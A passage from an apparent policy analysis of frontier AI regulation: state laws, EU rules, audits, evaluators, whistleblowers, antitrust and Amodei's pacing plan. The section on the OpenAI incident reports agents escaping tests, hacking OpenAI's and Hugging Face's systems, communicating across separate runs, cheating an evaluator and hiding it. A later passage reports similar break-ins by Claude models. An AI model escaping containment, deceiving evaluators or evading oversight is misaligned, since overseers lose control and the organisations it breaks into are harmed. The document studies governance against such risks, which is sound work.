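| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

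The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic was earning $3 million in less than half an hour in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, 500 times as much. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

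The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires companies to disclose information without letting the state judge whether a model is good or bad. But a developer in any of the three states writes its own framework, and California and Illinois can fine it for breaking that framework, which gives it a reason to promise as little as it can.

### What the laws leave out

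Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how these laws treat internal use. Their review dates from January 2026, before New York finished amending its law and Illinois passed one, but most of their findings still apply.

The first gap is unclear scope. In California and New York, a company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", and neither does Illinois, which copied the phrase. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. New York's new office could probably use its rulemaking power to define the term.

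The trigger for transparency reports is clearer. All three states require one when a company makes a model available to a third party. Giving one outside company access to an unreleased model would probably count, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. A developer does not have to publish a report on its best model as long as it shares the model with no one.

The second gap is that companies assess models at fixed points while the models keep changing. Suppose a developer assesses an internal model in January and then fine-tunes it daily, improving its score on some test by 1% each time. After 60 days the score is $1.01^{60} \approx 1.8$ times its original value. If the company's own rule requires a new assessment only when a single change adds 5%, these updates never trigger one. Quarterly summaries would reveal some of this, but Kwon and Casper note that the model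 keeps changing after each summary.

As written, the EU's Code handles this better because it requires a developer to update its report when a model gains new tools or much more computing power to run on. But the developer decides whether a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case, so many small changes could again go unreviewed.

The third gap is missing information. Regulators must know about a system before they can ask about it, and Kwon and Casper point out that developers in California and New York have to send only summaries, without the underlying test data, methods or incident logs. Illinois will add an auditor who can see more, but the regulator will still receive a summary. In the EU, the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures.

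A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. But its main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which would not deter a company that planned to use the model only internally.

For anyone worried about concentrated power, the states' definition of "catastrophic risk" is a bigger problem than any of these. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Even then, an incident counts only if the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An executive who personally directs a model to help seize power is providing human oversight, so the plan might not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal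 government. A company could report faithfully every quarter without disclosing that only three people can use its strongest model.

California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so such a contract could limit what the state can see.

### The OpenAI incident

In 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into its systems and Hugging Face's, which showed how hard it can be to notice a problem even from inside the company. No person directed the agents' individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, report that the agents communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and that they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but they made a new one within days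 of the evaluations restarting.

OpenAI's engineers had full access, but it took them until July to understand the traffic they had seen in May. They lacked a reason to connect one odd observation with the others.

It is unclear whether California's law, the only one of the three state laws then in force, required OpenAI to report this. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve actual harm, such as a death or a large-scale catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attempt to hide the cheating might qualify, but the definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is one.

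Even if the incident qualified, California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers it, and OpenAI could say it did so in July. Illinois's 72-hour period starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A court might decide that OpenAI had such facts in May, even if no one had connected them. That wording gives companies a reason to investigate strange traffic quickly, or possibly to avoid investigating it.

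The incident has led to a dispute in Europe over whether the AI Act covers this kind of internal testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

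The lawyers' case has some support in the text. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system on the market or "into service". This exclusion seems to cover an agent that a developer is still evaluating.

Kwon and Casper, writing before the incident became public, read the exemptions narrowly. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use, so in their view a working internal tool is already covered. A separate exemption for scientific research applies only to systems built solely for research, so it would not exempt AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Signatories to the Code have also agreed to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it.

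This reading is convincing for an AI system that writes a company's code every day, but less so for an agent in a test, because the company isn't yet relying on its work. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real, but OpenAI had meant the tests to stay in a closed environment. If the lawyers' reading is accepted, the EU could regulate a model once employees start using it but would have little power over the testing stage, when these agents escaped.

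Anthropic's response shows how rare such events can be in the records. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into real organizations' systems. Suppose that each incident appeared in only one transcript. An inspector who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a chance of

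$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{4}{141{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 2.8\%$$

of opening even one of the four. To have an even chance, the inspector would have had to read about 22,000. And since the count rose from three to four, a search of the whole collection apparently missed one at first.

### Audits

Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This assessment would cover part of the governance map that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

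The audit checks whether a developer has kept the promises in its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass while doing something dangerous. Incident reporting is in a different section of the law, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the framework covers it.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Concentration makes this worse, because there may be only half a dozen companies to audit, and an auditor that lost one would lose a large part of the market. A state could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for the audits.

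The company can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they would make it hard to search 141,000 transcripts or compare a log from May with one from July.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to have some, but it never requires developers to provide them. If only the company and its auditor have read the full report, others could find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

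Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits against the companies that commission them, and it advises developers to review how legal privilege applies. This is sensible advice for a client, but it could lead companies to route their most candid discussions through lawyers, where auditors may not be able to see them.

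### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit due in December would have been of little use in May 2026. An evaluator who works at the company all year could notice a problem sooner and ask the engineers about it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI, to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access.

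Such evaluators could follow a model from training to internal use, which would help when models change between assessments. They could also see how people behave when a deadline conflicts with a safety rule. But they would have only employee-level access, so if a few leaders kept a project from most of their staff, they would presumably keep it from the evaluators too. Frontier developers already restrict sensitive work for good security reasons, so an evaluator could not treat every restriction as suspicious.

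Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside evaluators whom the company neither pays nor controls, even if they work in its building. The money could come from the government or a charge on the industry. From 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and could fund evaluators the same way.

Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, including mistaken ones. They may also sign agreements that stop them from telling the public what they find. Since the commitments to give evaluators access are voluntary, a company could withdraw it when it became inconvenient. Evaluators can warn people, but they can't stop anything unless a contract or law gives them that power.

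### Reports from cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their cloud providers have independent records of how many chips they rent, where the chips are, when they run and how much power they draw. The providers can report this without reading the companies' code, but the California and Illinois laws don't require them to.

These records would be most useful for finding developers that a regulator doesn't know about. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of that, a company with 50,000 H100s needs

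$$\frac{10^{26}}{50{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 58 days, to reach the states' threshold. A cloud provider would notice an order of that size. California has no register of frontier developers, so a report from the provider could alert it to one.

The same records would reveal much less about a known developer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, enough to perform $10^{26}$ operations in a little over three days. The provider would see an enormous number of chips busy all year and might not be able to tell one large training run from thousands of experiments, or from agents working on the company's next model. A developer could also split its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it.

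Some developers have no independent compute provider. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI mostly use their own companies' data centers, and together they accounted for about half of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. A report on Google DeepMind from Google's cloud business would still be a form of self-report. Providers that are separate companies can also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and SpaceX competes with it.

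Providers would pay for reporting at first and probably pass the cost on to their customers. The extra cost should be small, since providers already measure usage for billing. Customers may object more to a provider and a regulator both holding a detailed record of when they train models.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that never appear in an invoice or official document, such as a manager's instruction to leave a test result out of a report. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give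 the employee monthly updates on the complaint, and inform directors every quarter.

Illinois has similar rules. New York has none in its AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on general whistleblower law. The special protections might not cover someone who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026 and said publicly that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". The recipients the law lists are mainly officials and people in the company who can investigate, and they do not include the public.

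The narrow definition of catastrophic risk also makes it unclear which employee reports are protected. An employee who discovered that an executive was giving a model a secret loyalty would have to argue that this created one of the listed dangers or broke the company's published framework. Explicitly protecting reports about who controls a model, and about attempts to conceal that control, would remove this uncertainty.

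Whistleblowers bear most of the risk of this check. If they are fired, they may not win in court until years later, and in an industry with so few leading employers, a reputation for disloyalty can end a career. In a team of four, the author of an anonymous report is also easy to identify. Whistleblowing also requires someone to recognize that there is something to report. The engineers who saw the strange traffic at OpenAI in May could not have reported the break-in, because they hadn't recognized it.

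These checks would work better together. If a cloud record showed a large amount of unexplained computing in March, an evaluator would have a reason to ask about that month, and an employee could say which project it was. A tip like that would also give the inspector with 141,000 transcripts a much better chance of finding the relevant ones.

### The costs of disclosure

Some of the information a regulator would want, such as how a company trains or tests its models, would also be valuable to competitors. Kwon and Casper accept that these are legitimate secrets and that officials could leak them or lose them in a security breach. They note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already examine confidential information without publishing it. Doing the same for AI would require secure facilities and staff with scarce expertise.

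Confidentiality also keeps the public from knowing whether the regulator is doing its job. California will publish an annual report on safety incidents from 2027, but the information has to be anonymous and aggregated. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the interesting details to stop readers from guessing which company was involved.

Security is a stronger reason for caution than trade secrets. An internal model may be more capable than any model on sale, which makes it attractive to thieves and foreign governments. Every inspector with access is another person a spy could bribe or deceive, and a file describing a company's defenses is itself worth stealing. On-site inspection reduces these risks but slows the inspector's work.

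Disclosure could also make companies race. A developer that learns its rival is three months ahead may cut its safety tests short to catch up. But if companies tend to overestimate each other, reliable reports could ease the pressure by showing them that they have more time than they thought. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is more common. Telling regulators first and publishing after a short delay, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would help if disclosure does make companies race.

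Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If frameworks, reports and audits cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to match all three state laws. OpenAI may have wanted a single national standard or thought the rules were right, but a large developer can also support such rules knowing that a smaller rival would find them harder to afford.

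The states' revenue threshold protects smaller companies from most of this burden. The compute threshold also excludes many, but Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above it will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory's capabilities. A company with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and use it only for its own research. It would have too little revenue to count as a "large frontier developer", so California would not require it to have a safety framework or report on internal use. It also would not have to publish a transparency report, because it would never release the model. It would still have to report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A threshold based on annual compute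 spending would cover this company while exempting small ones.

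## Proposals to limit the power of developers

A regulator that learned from these disclosures that only three people could use a company's strongest model would still need the power to change that. Governments already have competition law, which can stop a company from buying a rival or locking its suppliers into exclusive deals. Newer proposals would let a regulator block a training run, require developers to divide authority among their staff, or move frontier development into a public project.

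| Proposal | Trigger | Who acts | What it can stop | What they need to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | A planned purchase | Competition authorities | The purchase | Market shares | The company grows without buying anyone |
| Limits on exclusive deals | A contract that shuts out rivals | Authorities and courts | The contract | Its terms | The case takes years |
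| Separating cloud businesses from developers | One company owning both | A legislature or court | A cloud company favoring its own laboratory | Who owns what | The laboratory stays just as capable |
| Power to block | Signs of serious danger | A regulator | Training, internal use or release | What unreleased models can do | Officials learn too late, or play favorites |
| Waiting period | A much more capable model | A regulator | Using that model to build the next one | When it was ready | The developer starts the clock early |
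| Shared authority in the company | An important decision | Several named people | That decision | What the staff can see | One person appoints them all |
| Single public project | An agreement among governments | Those governments | Private frontier training | Where the large data centers are | No rival is left to check it |

### Competition law

Merger review is the easiest of these powers to use, because companies must notify the authorities before a large purchase. US law bars purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies usually start by looking at market shares. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British processor designer, and the companies dropped the deal two months later.

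Cloud companies and AI developers have mostly formed partnerships instead of merging. The UK's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gained control since. In 2024 it had also decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside its merger rules. A developer that grows by renting chips and hiring researchers may never make a deal that a merger authority can review.

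Authorities can also challenge contracts that shut out rivals. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini app. He included Gemini, which had no monopoly, to keep Google from repeating in AI what it had done in search. The ruling came almost five years after the Justice Department filed the case in October 2020. If Mozilla is right that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, it would double more than ten times during a case that long.

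Exclusive deals for compute would be harder to challenge. Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, but that was only about 2% of the H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025, so rivals could still seek compute elsewhere.

A more drastic remedy is to stop one company from both renting out computing power and building frontier models. The United States did something similar in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favor their own coal over a competitor's. Applied to AI, the rule would force Google to give up either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. If the half of Google's compute that serves cloud customers went to a new owner, the two successors would together contribute about 313 points to the ownership HHI, down from Google's 625. Anthropic would no longer rent from a competitor. But DeepMind would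 keep its models and the people in charge of them, and the rule would not affect Meta, which has no cloud business.

All these remedies depend on harm to competition, which authorities look for in prices, quality, choice and innovation. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers and no market share. A developer that automated its research and pulled far ahead of the others would break no competition law, because US law punishes only unfair ways of getting or keeping a monopoly. Antitrust law does even less to limit political power. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may lobby the government together without violating antitrust law, even if they hope to hurt their competitors.

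Some reformers would therefore make one body responsible for both safety and competition. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and encourage competition. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies would be incomplete without rules for the cloud services, search engines and browsers those companies rely on. Such an agency could at least treat a large internal lead as a safety problem when it was not yet a competition problem.

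### Regulating the company instead of the model

Any rule for frontier developers has to specify who counts as one. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should pick out companies by their own characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or compute, rather than by those of any one model.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, is an example of the model-based approach. It applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

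Training compute is also becoming difficult to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or that used in a failed run that the company restarted from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, all its use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could choose whichever way of counting compute kept them below the threshold.

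Regulating particular uses of AI would avoid the problem of measuring training, but it would put much of the burden on the businesses that use the models. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that such rules focus on products after the developer has already settled how capable the model is, and so pay little attention to concentrated power further up the supply chain.

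A law that regulates companies rather than models could cover practices such as how a developer protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for insider sabotage. Financial and insurance regulation already targets companies. A legislature could use the same approach to limit how many people can direct an unreleased model without supervision, though Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do.

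Other proposals combine several measures to decide which developers to cover. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover a developer only if it had trained or started training a model with $10^{26}$ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, bases its requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests.

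| Trigger | Example | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and revenue | Most duties in California's SB 53 | A rich laboratory with nothing to sell |
| Training compute and training costs | ARI | A developer whose methods need less compute |
| Revenue and resources | Frontier Act | Depends on the figures chosen |
| Annual spending on research or compute | Ball and Ramakrishnan | A small group with a stolen model |
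| Performance within a year of the best | *Frontier AI Auditing* | A developer whose best model nobody outside has tested |

The performance test would cover the most developers. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the closed ones, so the developers of those open-weight models would count too. But the test requires comparing models that outsiders often cannot see. A spending trigger is probably more practical, because a company has accounts whether or not it releases its models.

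### Power to block or delay

The US government has already used such a power without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

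These episodes are strong evidence that a government can stop a frontier developer when it wants to. They also show that this power is dangerous, because an official who negotiates privately with each company can reward the cooperative ones.

ARI would replace this with written rules. Named senior officials could order a halt to training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would lapse if the court took too long to rule. ARI expects officials to rarely need this power, because each developer's safety framework would already have to list the conditions for stopping. If the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would pause until they resolved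 the dispute.

The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems. Both bills are better suited to a model that is about to cause a disaster than to a slow accumulation of power. An executive who gave a model a secret loyalty might not use it for years, and a judge could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent.

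A regulator with the power to approve training runs could act before an emergency. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments first require developers to report large training runs, then to assess their risks, and eventually to get approval in advance. The developer would have to show that the run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear plant must do for the plant. Companies that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. But the regulator would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, and much of a developer's progress comes from experiments that may be too small to need approval.

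A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban "superintelligence". According to WLRN, their summary of the bill defines the term to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Courts might have to decide whether the best current models already meet that definition.

### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei, whose company would be subject to most of these rules, published his own outline on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes five principles for a law:

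- Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.
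- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set them and could lengthen the wait.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on AI research automation. During the wait, a developer could still use its older model for research. If research proceeds at rate $a$ with the old model and $b$ with the new one, a wait of $w$ days costs the developer

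$$w\left(1 - \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

days of progress. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If it would add only 10%, the cost is about eight days. The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model would speed up research most, which is also when outsiders most need time to react.

The wait could also reduce the advantage of a lead. If capability doubles every three months, a company three months ahead has AI twice as capable as its rival's. If the wait stretched the doubling time to four months, the same lead would make the company's AI 1.7 times as capable.

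To enforce the wait, a regulator would have to know when the new model was ready and what it was doing afterwards. The exception for safety work is a weak point, because a better way to find a model's mistakes can also be used to train a stronger one. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own proposal, which would have developers publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. A company that records these times itself can manipulate them, so the researchers want an outside supervisor to record them.

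A speed limit leaves the developers in the same order. The capability thresholds would do more to close the gap, because the others could catch up while the leader waits at a threshold, unless the leader is also the first to meet the safety requirement. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar ceiling that would require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

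Neither Amodei's areas for testing nor ARI's list of risks directly covers a developer's own leaders using a model to gain power. Amodei wants tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, but a model could pass all of them while obeying one executive.

A law like this would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, if every Democrat voted in favor.

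### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but companies that make many small custom models cannot. In August he had called approval before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, quotes his prediction that the delays would let China win.

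The objection about small models mostly does not apply to this plan, because Amodei would limit it to frontier companies. Axios reported a different reply from AI safety advocates, who say that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Exempting small developers would address Sacks's objection but would leave out the models that worry these advocates.

Sacks's argument is stronger for a company that is about to reach the frontier, because fixed costs would take up a larger share of its budget. Such a challenger could reduce concentration. A legislature could exempt it for a few years or charge the established developers for its audits.

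Amodei's other positions make capture a less convincing explanation of his motives. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. The plan could still help Anthropic even if he is sincere. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, responding to his September essay, argued that the plan would benefit large companies at the expense of newcomers. It also reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, a contract that Accenture would presumably not want to lose.

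Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar, who wants Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the tests and reports would constrain developers. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its real policy. He also says the evaluators now inside the laboratories have less access than employees, partly because the companies are protecting their intellectual property.

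*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticized the September essay for likening evaluators invited by a company to bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this criticism because it would give regulators the power to block, but nothing comparable binds Anthropic until Congress acts.

### Checks inside the developer

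Developers could divide power among their own staff without waiting for Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose assigning a named person to every important decision and requiring a record before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone whose pay does not depend on the outcome would have to argue against the decision beforehand. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker pull a cord to stop the production line without fear of punishment.

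Shared authority works only if the people who share it are independent. Suppose three people must approve an improper use of a model, and each has a 50% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$. If they all follow the chief executive, the chance is still 50%. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose an outside supervisor who could halt a short list of actions and whom the chief executive could not dismiss. The laboratories would pay for supervisors through a shared fund. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop any action.

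Rules on how staff use models would cover the many decisions too small for such a record. For example, a developer could require two people to approve any use of a helpful-only model and have someone outside the user's team review the logs. AI agents need rules too, because they can keep running after the person who started them has moved on to other work. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each agent a named owner, a stated purpose, the minimum permissions for that purpose, and an expiry date. These rules work only if the logs are complete and senior people cannot exempt themselves.

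A developer can also train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Forethought recommends publishing rules against such help, and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains one that covers even requests from Anthropic. The rule is meant to replace some of the resistance that a coup plotter would once have met from soldiers and officials. But the company writes the rule, trains the model to follow it, and can train another model without it. Outsiders would therefore need to test the models that staff use, including those without safeguards.

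In principle, boards and trusts with a separate mandate can act against managers. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to have an independent board committee receive reports on their AI controls and make sure managers fix any problems. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* notes that the accord does not specify who would choose the outside auditors. A committee also depends on what managers tell it, and the people who appoint its members may be able to replace them.

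Some evidence suggests that developers restrain themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Each delay probably hurt the company, so these were real constraints.

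However, managers could have reversed the outcome in any of these cases, and none shows a board, trust or employee stopping something the chief executive wanted to do. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within five days. Claude's refusals at a federal agency show that a model's rules can frustrate a powerful customer, but Anthropic later resolved them, so they do not show that the rules could constrain Anthropic itself. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

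### When rivals agree to slow down

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, so an agreement among all developers would be more useful, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a promise to slow AI development as competitors restricting output or innovation.

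A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers competing on price would design unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous.

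Antitrust law usually allows companies to share research on how to detect a deceptive model, since sharing it need not limit what anyone sells. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of certain joint research and standards work, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Sharing release dates or compute plans would be riskier, although companies would need this information to check whether a rival was really slowing down.

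In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for an antitrust waiver so that the laboratories could discuss joint limits, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

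Suspicion of antitrust waivers is reasonable, because a broad waiver would let the most powerful companies in the industry set its pace in private. They could agree on a limit that suited them all, or use safety meetings to discuss prices and customers. A narrow waiver could allow agreements only on tests, safeguards and training delays, require officials to attend the meetings and minutes to be published, and expire on a set date.

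The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. To use such an agreement to slow AI, the president would have to find that doing so served national defense, which seems unlikely while the administration wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule, not making an agreement with each other. They could even lobby for it together. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November plan to the private coordination he wanted in September. The November plan also leaves the final decision to elected officials.

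### A single public project

Belfield also proposes removing the rivalry. The United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies to carry out frontier training. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and then absorb the remaining projects. Governments outside the partnership would have a reason to cooperate with the wider system of safety rules, because only countries with approved regulation could import the most advanced chips.

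Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. Its members would not need to race each other, and they could keep the most dangerous models in a few well-guarded facilities. Governments would inspect large data centers and collect reports on how much their chips were used, to make sure nobody was training a rival model in secret.

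The project would concentrate capability more than any other proposal here. If it absorbed every frontier developer, the HHI for the frontier would be 10,000, the maximum. Whether it also concentrated control would depend on how its members shared decisions. If five governments each had to approve a major training run, and each had its own inspectors and its own access to the strongest model, more independent people could block one than at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

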